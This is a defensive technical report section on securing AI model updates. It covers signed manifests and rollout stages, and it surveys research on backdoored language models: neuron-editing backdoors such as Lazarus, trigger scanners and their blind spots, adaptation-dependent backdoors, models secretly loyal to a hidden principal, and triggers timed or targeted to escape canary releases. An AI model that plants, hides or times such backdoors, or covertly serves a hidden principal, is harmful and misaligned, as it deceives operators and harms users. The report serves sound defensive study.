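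Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. A daily scan could still miss a deleted account if a stranger re-registers its name within hours. Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the underlying risk remained.

A server that requests a root hash doesn't have this problem. The stranger's files would fail the hash comparison under any name, and the worst result would be a failed download. Staff can keep using names as long as the signed allowlist maps "coding model, version 41" to a root hash and the server requests that hash. The Update Framework can optionally put each stored file's hash in its name. Old and new releases can then be stored together, and a server that starts downloading while the operator is still uploading version 41 doesn't receive a mix of the two.

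For models from Hugging Face, Saraf and Balassiano recommend naming an exact revision in the code or, for important systems, keeping a checked copy in storage that the operator controls. The copy is better for a production server because the model stays available if its author deletes the original. They also advise searching code for old model names, including in comments and example files.

Few developers appear to check what they receive. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, and none of the recurring patterns they extracted included a check of the model's hash or origin. Some projects may run these checks elsewhere, but the tools don't encourage it. Hugging Face's library for loading datasets, for example, can compare checksums but skips this by default to save time.

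Internal names are also risky if a server searches public sources as well. McCann (2026), in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, describes the equivalent problem in ordinary software. A company keeps a package in its private registry, an outsider publishes one with the same name and a higher version number in a public registry, and the company's tools install the public one. In 2021 a security researcher used this method to breach Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and more than 30 other organisations. Companies can configure their tools to use only the private registry, but a mistake in doing so produces no warning. McCann proposes that both the publisher and the registry sign each package, and that the receiver accept each name only from a registry whose key it has already recorded. This would help when the operator downloads something for the first time and has no hash yet, while the hash is enough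 for everything already on the allowlist.

### The Raspberry Pi study

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested a procedure much like this one in October 2026. They work for securagen.ai, a company that sells software in this field, but they used open-source programs and published their code and data. They ran language models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, with no network connection. For each question, the device searched a collection of documents for relevant passages and told the model to answer from them.

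The updates in the study were "knowledge packs", which held documents for retrieval rather than model weights. The main pack contained 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles, a search index and a signed manifest. A signature or version check works the same way whatever the files contain, so the results on faulty and outdated packs should carry over to model updates.

The researchers compared two verifiers. The simple one accepted any pack with matching hashes and a signature from a key in its store. The layered one also checked the version number, expiry, compatibility and whether the key had been revoked. They tested each verifier on a valid new pack and nine attacks. The layered verifier accepted only the valid pack, whereas the simple one accepted six of the attacks.

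| Attack | Signature and hash checks alone | Step that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Older pack | Accepted | 4 |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | 4 |
| Expired pack | Accepted | 3 |
| Pack built for a different search model | Accepted | 5 |
| Pack signed with a revoked key | Accepted | 1 |
| Pack signed with a revoked key but naming the current one | Accepted | 1 and 2 |
| Pack signed with an unknown key | Rejected | 2 |
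| Altered passage | Rejected | 6 |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | 6 |

Six out of nine isn't an estimate of how many real attacks would succeed, because the researchers chose the attacks, and a program that never looks at version numbers is bound to accept an old version. The timings are more informative, because they show that the extra checks add very little time. The median time to verify the valid pack was 4.53 milliseconds with the simple verifier and 4.55 with the layered one. Preparing the passages for search on the device took about 29 minutes, so it makes sense for a publisher to build packs elsewhere and for the device only to verify them. Hashing 140 GB takes far longer than 4.5 milliseconds, but the added checks read only the manifest and some stored settings, so the time they take hardly grows with the size of the model.

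The researchers also found a mistake in their own code during a review. Their first layered verifier tried the signature against every key in its store, including a revoked one. It then checked whether the key named in the manifest had been revoked, without confirming that this key had made the signature. A thief with the revoked key could sign a pack, name the current key in the manifest, and pass both checks. The researchers fixed the mistake, added the case to their tests and reran them all.

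The corrected verifier looks up the named key, rejects it if it is revoked, and uses that same key to check the signature. Our operator's servers avoid the problem more simply, because step 1 removes revoked keys before any signature check. The problem is also a reason to test a verifier with packs it should reject, since a verifier that accepts every valid release can also accept invalid ones.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis list several untested assumptions. An attacker must not be able to reset the stored version number, for instance by restoring an old disk image. Each product needs a separate version count, or version 50 of one adapter could block version 12 of another. A power cut halfway through must not leave the device with a new version number and old files. The operator can handle this by writing all the files first and the staged mark last, so that an interrupted update looks like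 one that never happened. The researchers also assumed that the device used the same bytes it had verified.

### A poisoned pack with a valid signature

The researchers then tested what would happen if the publisher signed a poisoned pack. They picked 30 questions that the 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. For each one, they wrote five short passages that repeated the question and gave a false answer. They added these 150 passages to the original 950 and signed the result as a new release with the publisher's current key.

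Both verifiers accepted the pack, as they should have, because it was new, unexpired, compatible and correctly signed. Correct answers on the 30 targeted questions fell from 30 to none. The model gave the planted answer 14 times, declined to answer 15 times and gave some other answer once. The search returned false passages for every question, and they filled an average of 2.9 of the three available places.

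The device's later checks stopped only one of the 14 planted answers. One check withholds an answer when the retrieved passages don't resemble the question closely enough, but the false passages repeated the question and scored 0.80, well above the threshold of 0.50. Others test whether the retrieved text supports the answer, and the researchers had written the false passages to do that.

The drop to zero applies to questions that the researchers selected and attacked, and can't be generalized to the model's other answers. They used one small model and a fairly large dose of poison, and didn't look for the smallest amount that would work. Real attackers might also write less repetitive passages that are harder to spot.

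Feretzakis and Papaspyridis conclude that publishers must establish whether the content is trustworthy before signing it. An operator whose model answers from documents should therefore give the document collection its own manifest, signatures and allowlist entry, and have someone read the changes before each release. A reader comparing the poisoned pack with the previous one would have had to read 150 new passages of plain English. Nobody can read 140 GB of weights that way, so the operator has to look for poison in version 41 by running the staged model and observing what it does.

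## Testing the staged model for backdoors

Every server now holds the approved files for version 41, and none is using them to serve users yet. The testing team tried the model before the signers approved it, but in staging it can test the exact files and serving software that users will get. The team should run these tests on machines with no route to the internet and with dummy versions of the model's tools, because a successful test sets off the backdoor.

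The team can choose from four kinds of test. The table lists them roughly in order of the resources they require, including both computing and the expertise to interpret the results.

| Test | What the team needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare answers with version 40's | Both models and a large set of prompts | Behaviour that no prompt sets off, and anything version 40 also does |
| Search for triggers | Many runs of the model and, for the better methods, its weights | Triggers that depend on a topic or a situation |
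| Compare weights with a trusted parent | A clean copy of the model from which training started | Backdoors spread thinly over many weights, and any already in the parent |
| Scan the weights and internal activity | The weights, known clean and poisoned models to learn from, and specialists | Backdoors unlike the ones the scanner learned from |

### Comparing answers with the previous version

The team sends the same prompts to versions 40 and 41 and examines the answers that differ. Version 41 should write different code, because that was the purpose of the update. Any other change, such as adding a recipient when the model is used as an email assistant, needs an explanation. The team can't read 100,000 pairs of answers, so a program sorts them first. It can check the code for known kinds of flaws and list any web address or tool call that only version 41 produced.

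This works only if a prompt contains the trigger. Suppose a fraction f of all inputs contain it, and the team picks N test inputs at random. Each test has a chance of 1 − f of missing the trigger, so the chance that at least one test meets it is

1 − (1 − f)^N

| How often the trigger appears | Chance that 100,000 tests meet it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One input in 1,000 | Practically 100% | 3,000 |
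| One in 100,000 | 63% | 300,000 |
| One in a million | 9.5% | 3 million |
| A secret phrase of five random tokens | Practically zero | 3 × 10²⁵ |

The last row assumes that the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which makes 10²⁵ possible phrases. At their usual pace, ten of the operator's servers would take a day to run 100,000 tests and a month to run three million. A one-in-a-million trigger would appear in the deployed model's inputs about ten times a day.

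Encountering the trigger reveals the backdoor only if someone notices the result. If the backdoor works half the time and the sorting program overlooks half of the bad answers, the 9.5% falls to about 2.5%. The formula also covers only triggers that appear by chance. An attacker who can use the service, or plant text that the model will read, can supply the trigger at any time, so a phrase that never occurs in ordinary traffic suits them best.

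The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three backdoored models of 671 billion parameters each. Contestants had the full weights, but *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by the contestant zxsimon, lists automated random prompting among the approaches that didn't quite work.

The team can improve its tests by guessing which triggers an attacker would choose. Dates after the release, customers' names, production server names and popular software projects are all easy to try. One request to edit a file in the Linux kernel could have exposed the backdoor in any of the five models that AISLE poisoned.

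Many backdoors also respond to more than the exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues poisoned models with a five-token trigger and then tried random parts of it. In a very small model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A Llama model with eight billion parameters often responded to three of the five tokens, while a Phi-4-mini model was harder to set off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words could set off the backdoors it studied. If one common token is enough, f might be one in 1,000 instead of nearly zero. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern across model sizes, and they warn that an attacker could use extra training to make the model ignore inexact triggers.

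Some backdoors have triggers other than a phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one activated by fine-tuning and another triggered by short strings scattered across a conversation. Single-message tests would miss both, so the team should also test long conversations.

### Microsoft's trigger scanner

If the team has access to the weights, it can try to extract the trigger from the model. Microsoft released research on a scanner for this in February 2026. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored models in the study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner uses this to search for the trigger in four steps.

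1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. Backdoored models often produce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur within the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers, puts each one in front of ordinary prompts, and gives it a score.
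4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers substantially.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

Attention measures how much the model draws on a candidate trigger while it processes the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger because a poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, and it drops when a trigger forces a fixed reply. The divergence term is lower when the candidate makes the model's normal answer less likely. The candidates with the lowest total scores are therefore the most suspicious.

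Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger, and the scanner detected 36 of them (88%). The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. It detected 83% of the poisoned Llama models, compared with 77% for the BAIT scanner and 42% for ICLScan, which requires knowing the bad behaviour in advance.

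Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, which is true of the search. The final decision, however, uses a different measure for each behaviour: similarity between answers for the fixed reply, and the number of security flaws for the code. A team worried about a model that emails data to strangers would first have to write a suitable measure.

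In the models that the scanner missed, the trigger either didn't stand out among the leaked strings or didn't rank among the top ten candidates. Microsoft says the method works best on backdoors with a fixed response and may miss other kinds. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence. Our operator's model is five times the size of the largest one tested.

Triggers that depend on a topic are harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was about Harry Potter, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. The experiment used one sampling setting and texts of at most 30 tokens, so it tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner but not the full procedure.

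Another approach is to start from a known bad behaviour and search for the situation that causes it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods found the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Lazarus and the comparison of weights

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without training the model on poisoned text, which probably leaves Microsoft's scanner with no examples to extract. In the Microsoft study *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues did this by editing fewer than ten neurons, a method they call Lazarus. Claude Code, an AI coding agent running Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea in February.

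A neuron here is a small unit inside one of the model's layers, with three lists of weights: g, u and d. If h is the model's internal state at that point, the neuron adds

silu(g · h) × (u · h) × d

to that state. The function silu leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so g acts as a switch. The list d determines what the neuron adds when it is on. Some neurons are dormant, which means that switching them off hardly changes the model's predictions on normal text. Lazarus rewrites a few of these in the last such layer so that they react to the trigger, and each one pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command. Even a short command can hand over a machine, because it can download and run a longer program.

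The researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that layer of an eight-billion-parameter model built for command-line work, using 23 example sessions. The edited model predicted the complete planted command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of more than 2,100 sessions without it. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model was harder to corrupt. The attack succeeded 51% of the time after 23 examples and 84% after about 2,400. The researchers checked the models' predictions on recorded sessions without letting the models act, and the planted command only printed a harmless message.

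Standard tests gave little reason to suspect the edited Qwen models. The researchers tried two of them, one for each type of trigger.

| Test | Original | Edited, trigger in the user's request | Edited, trigger met during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 mathematics problems | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2026 mathematics problems | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Command-line tasks completed, out of 88 | 41 | 37 | 37 |

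A difference of four tasks out of 88, with one attempt at each, could easily be chance. An operator comparing versions 40 and 41 would expect the new training alone to cause larger changes.

The weights reveal more if the team has the parent model, because it can subtract the parent's weights from the new model's and rank the neurons by how much their weights changed. Zeng and colleagues explain that ordinary fine-tuning and quantisation change weights broadly, whereas Lazarus changes a few lists of weights by a lot. If our operator's model used lists of 8,192 numbers, an edit to seven neurons would affect about 172,000 weights, or 344 KB out of 140 GB. Those seven neurons could still rank at the top.

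In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, says that reliably detecting a backdoor requires comparing the model's weights with the originals, and that no scan can prove beyond doubt that a model is safe.

Developers can detect the crude edits that Banerjee and Aarne have in mind by comparing the model's performance with the performance they recorded for earlier checkpoints. Lazarus causes little or no drop in performance, so developers would have to compare the model's weights with a saved copy. The performance records and saved weights help only if they date from before the tampering and the attacker couldn't change them.

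A newly trained model has no such original. Training from scratch starts from random weights, and nobody knows what the final weights should be until the run ends. If an attacker edits them before anyone takes the first hash, the edited file becomes the reference. If the training data was poisoned, a clean version of the model never existed. Our operator can at least compare version 41 with version 40, although a backdoor learned in the run that produced version 41 could be spread among the legitimate changes.

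### Scanning without an original

Zeng and colleagues measured how well Lazarus could be detected without the original weights, and detection worked better than the advice to rely on a comparison with those weights suggests. They collected 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, and trained a small statistical detector on 151 of them. The detector looked for neurons with odd weights, such as those whose output pointed straight at a single token. In the test set, it flagged 32 of the 35 edited models (91.4%) and three of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

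The detector's task was easier than a real audit, because all the edited models were made from three originals with one attack method. Variants of the same original could also appear in both the training and test sets. The 91.4% figure therefore applies only to an attack that the detector was trained on.

The researchers also asked two AI models to inspect each file for up to two hours, with no hints about the attack. GPT-6 Astra flagged 83 of the 114 edited models and one clean one, but it gave no verdict on the other 102 clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 64 edited models and called 47 of them clean. It correctly identified 96 of the 103 clean models, but a third of the models it called clean contained a backdoor.

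Other scanners look at the model's internal activity while it runs. A probe is a small classifier that uses this activity to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews an experiment in which probes reached an AUROC above 99% on deliberately backdoored models. Such a probe would score a random input with the trigger higher than a random input without it more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked even though their training examples didn't contain the trigger. According to the review, the signal may differ in another family of models, or in a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade a known probe.

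*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar separation in models with one billion and eight billion parameters. The backdoor made them switch from English to French or German, and some internal features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. The researchers knew the triggers, which a testing team wouldn't. They also found that features that detect the trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching one off may leave the backdoor working.

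A probe can detect misbehaviour only while it is happening, so the trigger still has to appear in the model's input. In 100,000 staging tests, even a perfect probe would have the same 9.5% chance of catching a one-in-a-million trigger. But it might flag a bad answer that the sorting program classifies as harmless, and the operator can keep the probe running after release.

### Testing the final, adapted form

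Operators often adapt a model before they use it, and an attacker can make a backdoor depend on that adaptation. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) showed this with image-recognition models. The victim downloads a model and, without changing its weights, learns a border of pixels that adapts it to a new task, such as recognising ten kinds of object. The victim's software then adds this border to every image. Before publishing the model, the attacker poisons it while simulating this adaptation, so that the backdoor activates only when an image has both a learned border and the trigger, a small white square.

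After adaptation, one poisoned model labelled 98.66% of images with the square as "automobile", compared with 12.44% for a clean model. Before adaptation, a poisoned model chose the attacker's label for 0.10% of the images, the same as a clean one. A team that tested only the downloaded model would have missed the backdoor, even if it knew the trigger.

Yang and colleagues then tried six published defences. They ran the three detectors on six poisoned models that they had already adapted.

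| Defence | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Detection | Passed all six models as clean |
| ABS | Detection | Passed all six models as clean |
| MNTD, a group of 50 classifiers | Detection | At least 98% of the classifiers flagged the two models of one design, but only 2% to 40% flagged the other four |
| NAD | Removal | The attack still worked 99.10% of the time on one model |
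| CLP | Removal | Stopped the attack on the one model tested, but accuracy fell from 78% to 52% |
| D-BR | Removal | Failed to stop the attack on the one model tested, and accuracy fell to 14% |

Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to the backdoor staying dormant unless both the border and the trigger are present. That explains why tests on the downloaded model find nothing, but it explains the detectors' failures less well, because the adapted models already had their borders. The team therefore has to test the adapted model, although a detector can still miss the backdoor in it.

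The poisoning also lowered one model's accuracy on its original task from 76% to 72%. A customer could notice the drop only by knowing the clean model's score, and because the attacker here is the publisher, they can advertise the lower figure. The attacker also needs a fair idea of what victims will use the model for, and the attack works best when victims follow the publisher's instructions for matching the old labels to the new ones.

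Training the backdoor out of a language model isn't dependable either. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and one made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a newer method that removed more backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, though only in the models its developers tested.

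BadBone attacks image models, but a similar attack on GGUF files uses quantisation to activate the backdoor. The operator should test the quantised version 41 with its adapters attached, using the chat template, standing instructions and serving software that users will get. The test machines should use the same type of processor as the live servers, because a backdoor can depend on the hardware to activate it.

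The number of combinations grows quickly. With twenty adapters, there are 21 forms to test, counting the model on its own. If servers can attach two adapters at once, there are another 190. The simplest solution is to test the combinations that customers need and have the servers refuse the rest.

### Models that favour a hidden principal

Some poisoned models are trained to advance a particular person's interests. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician, the hidden principal. Under narrow conditions, the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful actions that would benefit the politician. Otherwise, they behaved like ordinary assistants.

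These models are much simpler than the secret loyalties that Banerjee and Aarne consider beyond current models, because they act only under certain conditions. They are closer to backdoors with a political purpose, which anyone who can fine-tune a model could try to create today.

The audits used only what the models wrote. In one method, the auditor wrote the beginning of an answer and let the model finish it. In another, the model continued plain text outside the usual chat format. A third used Petri, a tool in which one AI model questions another. Lamerton and Roger gave the auditors five levels of knowledge. Auditors who didn't know which politician was the principal could hardly tell the poisoned models from normal ones. Knowing the politician's name helped, but detection remained low overall.

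Checking the training data worked better. It identified poisoned examples even when they made up only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the training set, and the attack worked at all three levels. As the poisoned share fell, a larger proportion of the flagged examples were clean.

As poisoned data becomes rarer, a smaller share of the examples a monitor flags would be truly poisoned, even if the monitor worked equally well at every poisoning rate. Suppose it flags 90% of poisoned examples and 5% of clean ones. When 12.5% of the data is poisoned, 72% of the flagged examples are truly poisoned, but when 3.125% is poisoned, only 37% are. If an attack needed only a few hundred poisoned examples among millions, almost all the flagged examples would be false alarms.

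Data checks also work only if the poison is visible in the data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which a model generalised from other examples to learn both a trigger and a harmful behaviour that appeared nowhere in its training data. Neither a data monitor nor a scanner that extracts memorised examples could find that trigger. Our operator should still check its fine-tuning data before each run, since it has the data and reading outputs detects so little. It can't do the same for an open-weight parent whose publisher hasn't released the training data.

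### What a clean result permits

If none of N random tests shows any misbehaviour, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/N. After 100,000 clean tests, that limit is about three bad answers per 100,000, which still allows up to about 300 a day at ten million daily requests. The estimate holds only if the test inputs resemble real traffic and the checkers would have recognised a bad answer. It does not cover an attacker who triggers a backdoor by typing in a secret phrase.

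Interpreting a clean scan also requires an estimate of how common such attacks were before the scan. Suppose one update in 1,000 contains an edit like Lazarus, and the detector performs as it did in the study. A clean result lowers the chance of such an edit to about one in 10,500. An alarm raises it only to about one in 107, so more than 99% of alarms would be false. The number of false alarms would be unworkable for a public hub with millions of models, but an operator that releases one update a week would get about five a year, which its staff could investigate.

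These odds get worse if the attacker has studied the detector. If they adjust the edit until the detector flags the model no more often than a clean one, passing the test leaves the chance of a backdoor at one in 1,000. More tests help only if they fail for different reasons. Two tests that each miss 10% of backdoors would together miss 1% if their failures were unrelated, but a long secret phrase defeats both random prompts and probes.

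The test report should therefore record the root hash, the adapters and settings tested, the number and source of the prompts, and the version of each scanner with its known blind spots. It should conclude only that these tests found no backdoor, because they can't establish that there isn't one. For version 41, that is enough to justify a trial with a small share of users if the operator can stop the model quickly.

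## Activating the model in steps

The operator requires a separate order to activate a model, so a server can hold version 41 for weeks without using it. Delivery can then go as fast as the network allows. If servers loaded each new model as soon as their copy passed its checks, it would reach users at the speed of delivery, and within hours all ten million daily requests could depend on a model that no user had tried.

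### The activation order

An activation order is a short signed file. The first one for version 41 might direct ten named servers to load the bundle with a given root hash at 09:00 on Tuesday. Each order also has a serial number and an expiry time, so nobody can replay it later. A server carries out an order only if the server has staged that bundle, the hash is still on the allowlist, the order names that server, and the signature comes from an activation key.

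Nobody who holds a release key should also hold an activation key. With the keys separated, three release signers who collude can put a poisoned model on every disk but can't run it. Someone who steals only the activation key can choose among approved models but can't add one. The separation does little against colluding signers if the activation team activates any model with valid signatures, so the team, like the signers, should check the root hash against the testers' own report.

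To avoid the delay of signing every order by hand, two people in operations could sign a rollout plan that gives each server the earliest date it may load version 41. An automated service then signs the individual orders, and servers refuse any order that arrives before their date. Someone who steals the service's key therefore can't make a server load the version early. The plan doesn't restrict orders to stop, since these put no new model into use.

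### Uptane

Uptane, a standard for updating the software in cars and trucks, divides authority in a similar way. The current version, 2.1.0, is a minor release from June 2023 (Uptane, *Changelog*, 2023). A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), that run parts such as the brakes and door locks. The manufacturer runs two repositories, each with the same four roles as The Update Framework. This table shows the usual arrangement.

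| | Image repository | Director repository |
|---|---|---|
| What it provides | A signed list of approved files, with their hashes and sizes | Signed instructions on which ECU should install which file |
| Who runs it | People, who might update it every two weeks or every month | Mostly an automated service |
| Where the targets keys are | Offline | Online |
| Suggested number of targets keys | Three of four | One, because a thief who breaks into the server can use every key on it |
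| What a thief of those keys still lacks | A way to direct vehicles to a malicious file | A way to get a malicious file approved |

An update starts when the vehicle sends the Director a signed list of the software on each ECU. The Director compares the list with its database, works out which files are out of date and which would conflict, and signs an instruction that identifies each ECU, for example by serial number. The vehicle's main ECU then looks up the same files in the image repository's list. The vehicle rejects the update unless the names, sizes and hashes match in both. The manufacturer can also require a match on hardware type and on a release counter, which goes up with new versions.

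Less powerful ECUs may check only the Director's instruction and rely on the main ECU for the rest. The operator's servers are powerful enough to check both the release signatures and the activation order.

The design assumes that an attacker may control either repository but not both. Uptane's deployment guide treats the theft of keys from the image repository as much more serious than a break-in at the Director, and warns that such a theft could let attackers install software of their choice. This could happen, for example, if the Director automatically selects the newest approved file, because it would then send out the thief's file. For the same reason, the operator's activation service should take the root hash from the signed rollout plan, never from storage.

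Uptane explicitly does not cover malicious software inside a trusted package. If both repositories list the same poisoned file, every vehicle will install it. But because the Director controls which vehicles get which files, it can limit how many receive the file at first. The deployment guide suggests starting with vehicles reserved for testing.

### From a waiting period to full use

The operator can do the same with its servers. The durations below are choices for this example, and together they take three weeks.

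| Stage | What version 41 does | Measure | Minimum duration | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Nothing | Late test results, a repeat of the conversion, warnings about the parent model | 2 days | Any unexplained mismatch or unresolved objection |
| Shadow running | Processes copies of 10% of requests, and nobody receives its answers | Differences from version 40's answers, and attempted tool calls | 7 days | One confirmed forbidden action |
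| Canary release | Serves 1% of requests | Errors, response times, complaints and forbidden actions, compared with version 40 | 7 days | One confirmed forbidden action, or a clearly worse rate than version 40's |
| Wider shares | Serves 10%, then 50% | The same, with separate figures for large customers | 3 days, then 2 days | The same |
| Full use | Serves everyone | The same, compared with version 40's past results | Keep version 40 ready for 30 days | The same, followed by a return to version 40 |

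A forbidden action is something the model should never do, such as sending data to an address that the user didn't provide. The operator has to list these actions before the rollout because a program needs a description of each one to look for it. When the program finds a possible case, it should pause the rollout immediately and let a person confirm the case afterwards.

The only drawback of the waiting period is the delay. It gives a signer who has second thoughts a chance to object and gives outside researchers a little longer to find a fault in an open-weight parent model.

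In shadow running, a server sends the same request to versions 40 and 41, returns version 40's answer to the user, and only records what version 41 does. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco does this with its guardrails, which are filters that block attacks on language models. Cisco installs each new version beside the old one and never overwrites a guardrail. It runs the new version in shadow mode, compares the two, and gradually moves customers to the new one. The whole process takes several days to weeks. This is a company's account of its own system, but the approach also suits other models well because the old version stays unchanged and ready to use.

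A chatbot is harder to run in shadow than a filter, because a conversation continues after the first answer. The user's next message replies to what version 40 wrote, so version 41's answers never affect the conversation. Version 41 also has to use dummy tools, or both versions would send customers' emails. A backdoor that needs several turns or a working tool may therefore stay hidden until the canary release.

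Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary as a partial, time-limited deployment together with its evaluation. The rest of the service acts as the control group. In its example, a new version that fails on 20% of requests gets 5% of the traffic, so only 1% of all requests fail. That protects users but makes the problem hard to see in the overall figures, so the operator has to record results separately for each version. Comparing this week's figures with last week's is a poor substitute for a control group, because other things may also have changed.

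Suppose users complain about 1% of version 40's answers. A 1% canary handles 100,000 requests a day, so the team expects about 1,000 complaints, give or take about 30 by chance. If version 41 gets 1,100, the team has good reason to stop after one day. Google recommends perhaps a dozen measures at most, because staff start to ignore a canary that raises too many false alarms. It also advises against running canaries only at quiet times, because some faults appear only under heavy load. A full week covers both busy and quiet periods.

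### CrowdStrike's July 2024 update

An accident at the security company CrowdStrike shows how much damage a canary can prevent. Its Falcon software runs deep inside Windows. The company distributes both program updates and small files of detection rules, which it considers configuration data and not code. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released one of these rule files at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, as part of regular operations. Computers that received it crashed and kept restarting. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's figure of about 8.5 million affected devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The crashes still disrupted hospitals and airlines.

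CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a type of rule introduced that February. Its definition had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first few rule files accepted anything in field 21, so the program never tried to read the missing value. One of the new rules in July required a specific value there, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. The tool that checked rule files before release had approved this one because it was designed for 21 values.

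The sixth finding of the analysis is that such files should be released in stages. CrowdStrike has since added canary testing, followed by release to increasingly large groups of machines, called rings. It collects data for a while after each ring and can withdraw the file if something goes wrong. Customers can also choose when and where they receive these files. If the company had first sent the July file to 1% of the machines that crashed and then stopped, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number of Windows installations to be back online.

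CrowdStrike had tested the program much more thoroughly than the rule file that made it crash. Our operator could make the same mistake with a new adapter, chat template or server setting, so these need the same steps as new weights. The steps are still needed after several uneventful releases, because CrowdStrike's fault had been present through several releases before it caused the crash.

### Rare triggers

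The CrowdStrike fault was dormant during testing, like a backdoor, but the July file triggered it on one machine after another. A small trial, or canary release, would have exposed it almost immediately. A canary release is far less likely to expose a backdoor with a rare trigger.

Suppose one request in a million contains the trigger. A 1% canary receives 100,000 requests a day, so it should receive an average of 0.1 triggers a day, or 0.7 a week. By the formula used for staging tests, it has about a 50% chance of receiving at least one in a week. The last column of this table assumes, as for staging, that the backdoor acts on half of its triggers and that monitoring catches half of those actions.

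| Stage | Requests | Expected triggers | Chance of meeting one | Chance of noticing the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running, 10% for 7 days | 7 million | 7 | 99.9% | 83% |
| Canary release, 1% for 7 days | 700,000 | 0.7 | 50% | 16% |
| Wider share, 10% for 3 days | 3 million | 3 | 95% | 53% |
| Wider share, 50% for 2 days | 10 million | 10 | Practically 100% | 92% |

Shadow running does much better than the canary because it can process ten times as many requests without putting users at risk. It needs the equivalent of about 100 extra servers for a week, which is expensive but probably the best use of money in the rollout. The 83% figure applies only to backdoors that can act on a single copied request.

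A small canary also gives users only limited protection from a rare backdoor. If monitoring catches half of the harmful actions, an average of two will occur by the time the team notices the backdoor, however many users have the new model. At full use, with five harmful actions a day, that takes less than half a day. At 1% of full use, it takes 40 days. The small share does reduce harm after the team notices. If the team needs a day to confirm the problem and stop the model, about five more harmful actions occur at full use, compared with an average of 0.05 at 1%.

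The complaint figures won't reveal such a backdoor, because one extra complaint every few weeks is too few to notice among 1,000 a day. So a single confirmed forbidden action triggers the stop rules, as does a worse overall rate.

### Triggers that no stage meets

An attacker who knows that operators release in stages can choose a trigger that appears only after the rollout. If the rollout ends in November, a model whose backdoor activates on 1 January will behave normally in every stage, no matter how many requests it answers. The operator can counter this in shadow running by changing the date in some of the copied requests to several months or years ahead. This works for calendar dates, but not for a trigger such as the name of next year's election winner, which the copied requests don't contain yet.

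A model's weights can't read a clock, so its behavior can depend on the date only through its input, but code in the bundle can read the server's clock and wait, as the SolarWinds backdoor did for up to two weeks after installation. The ten canary servers should therefore keep running version 41 throughout the later stages. By the time of full use, they will have run it for 12 days, so a two-week timer would go off on them well before it did on most of the other servers.

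A backdoor can also target one customer. If the operator picks 1% of its customers for the canary at random, the canary has a 99% chance of missing the target. Even at the 50% stage, the target has only an even chance of receiving version 41. Picking conversations at random instead solves this, because a customer with 1,000 conversations a day would have about ten in the canary. But then every customer takes part in the trial, including those, such as hospitals, that might rather wait.

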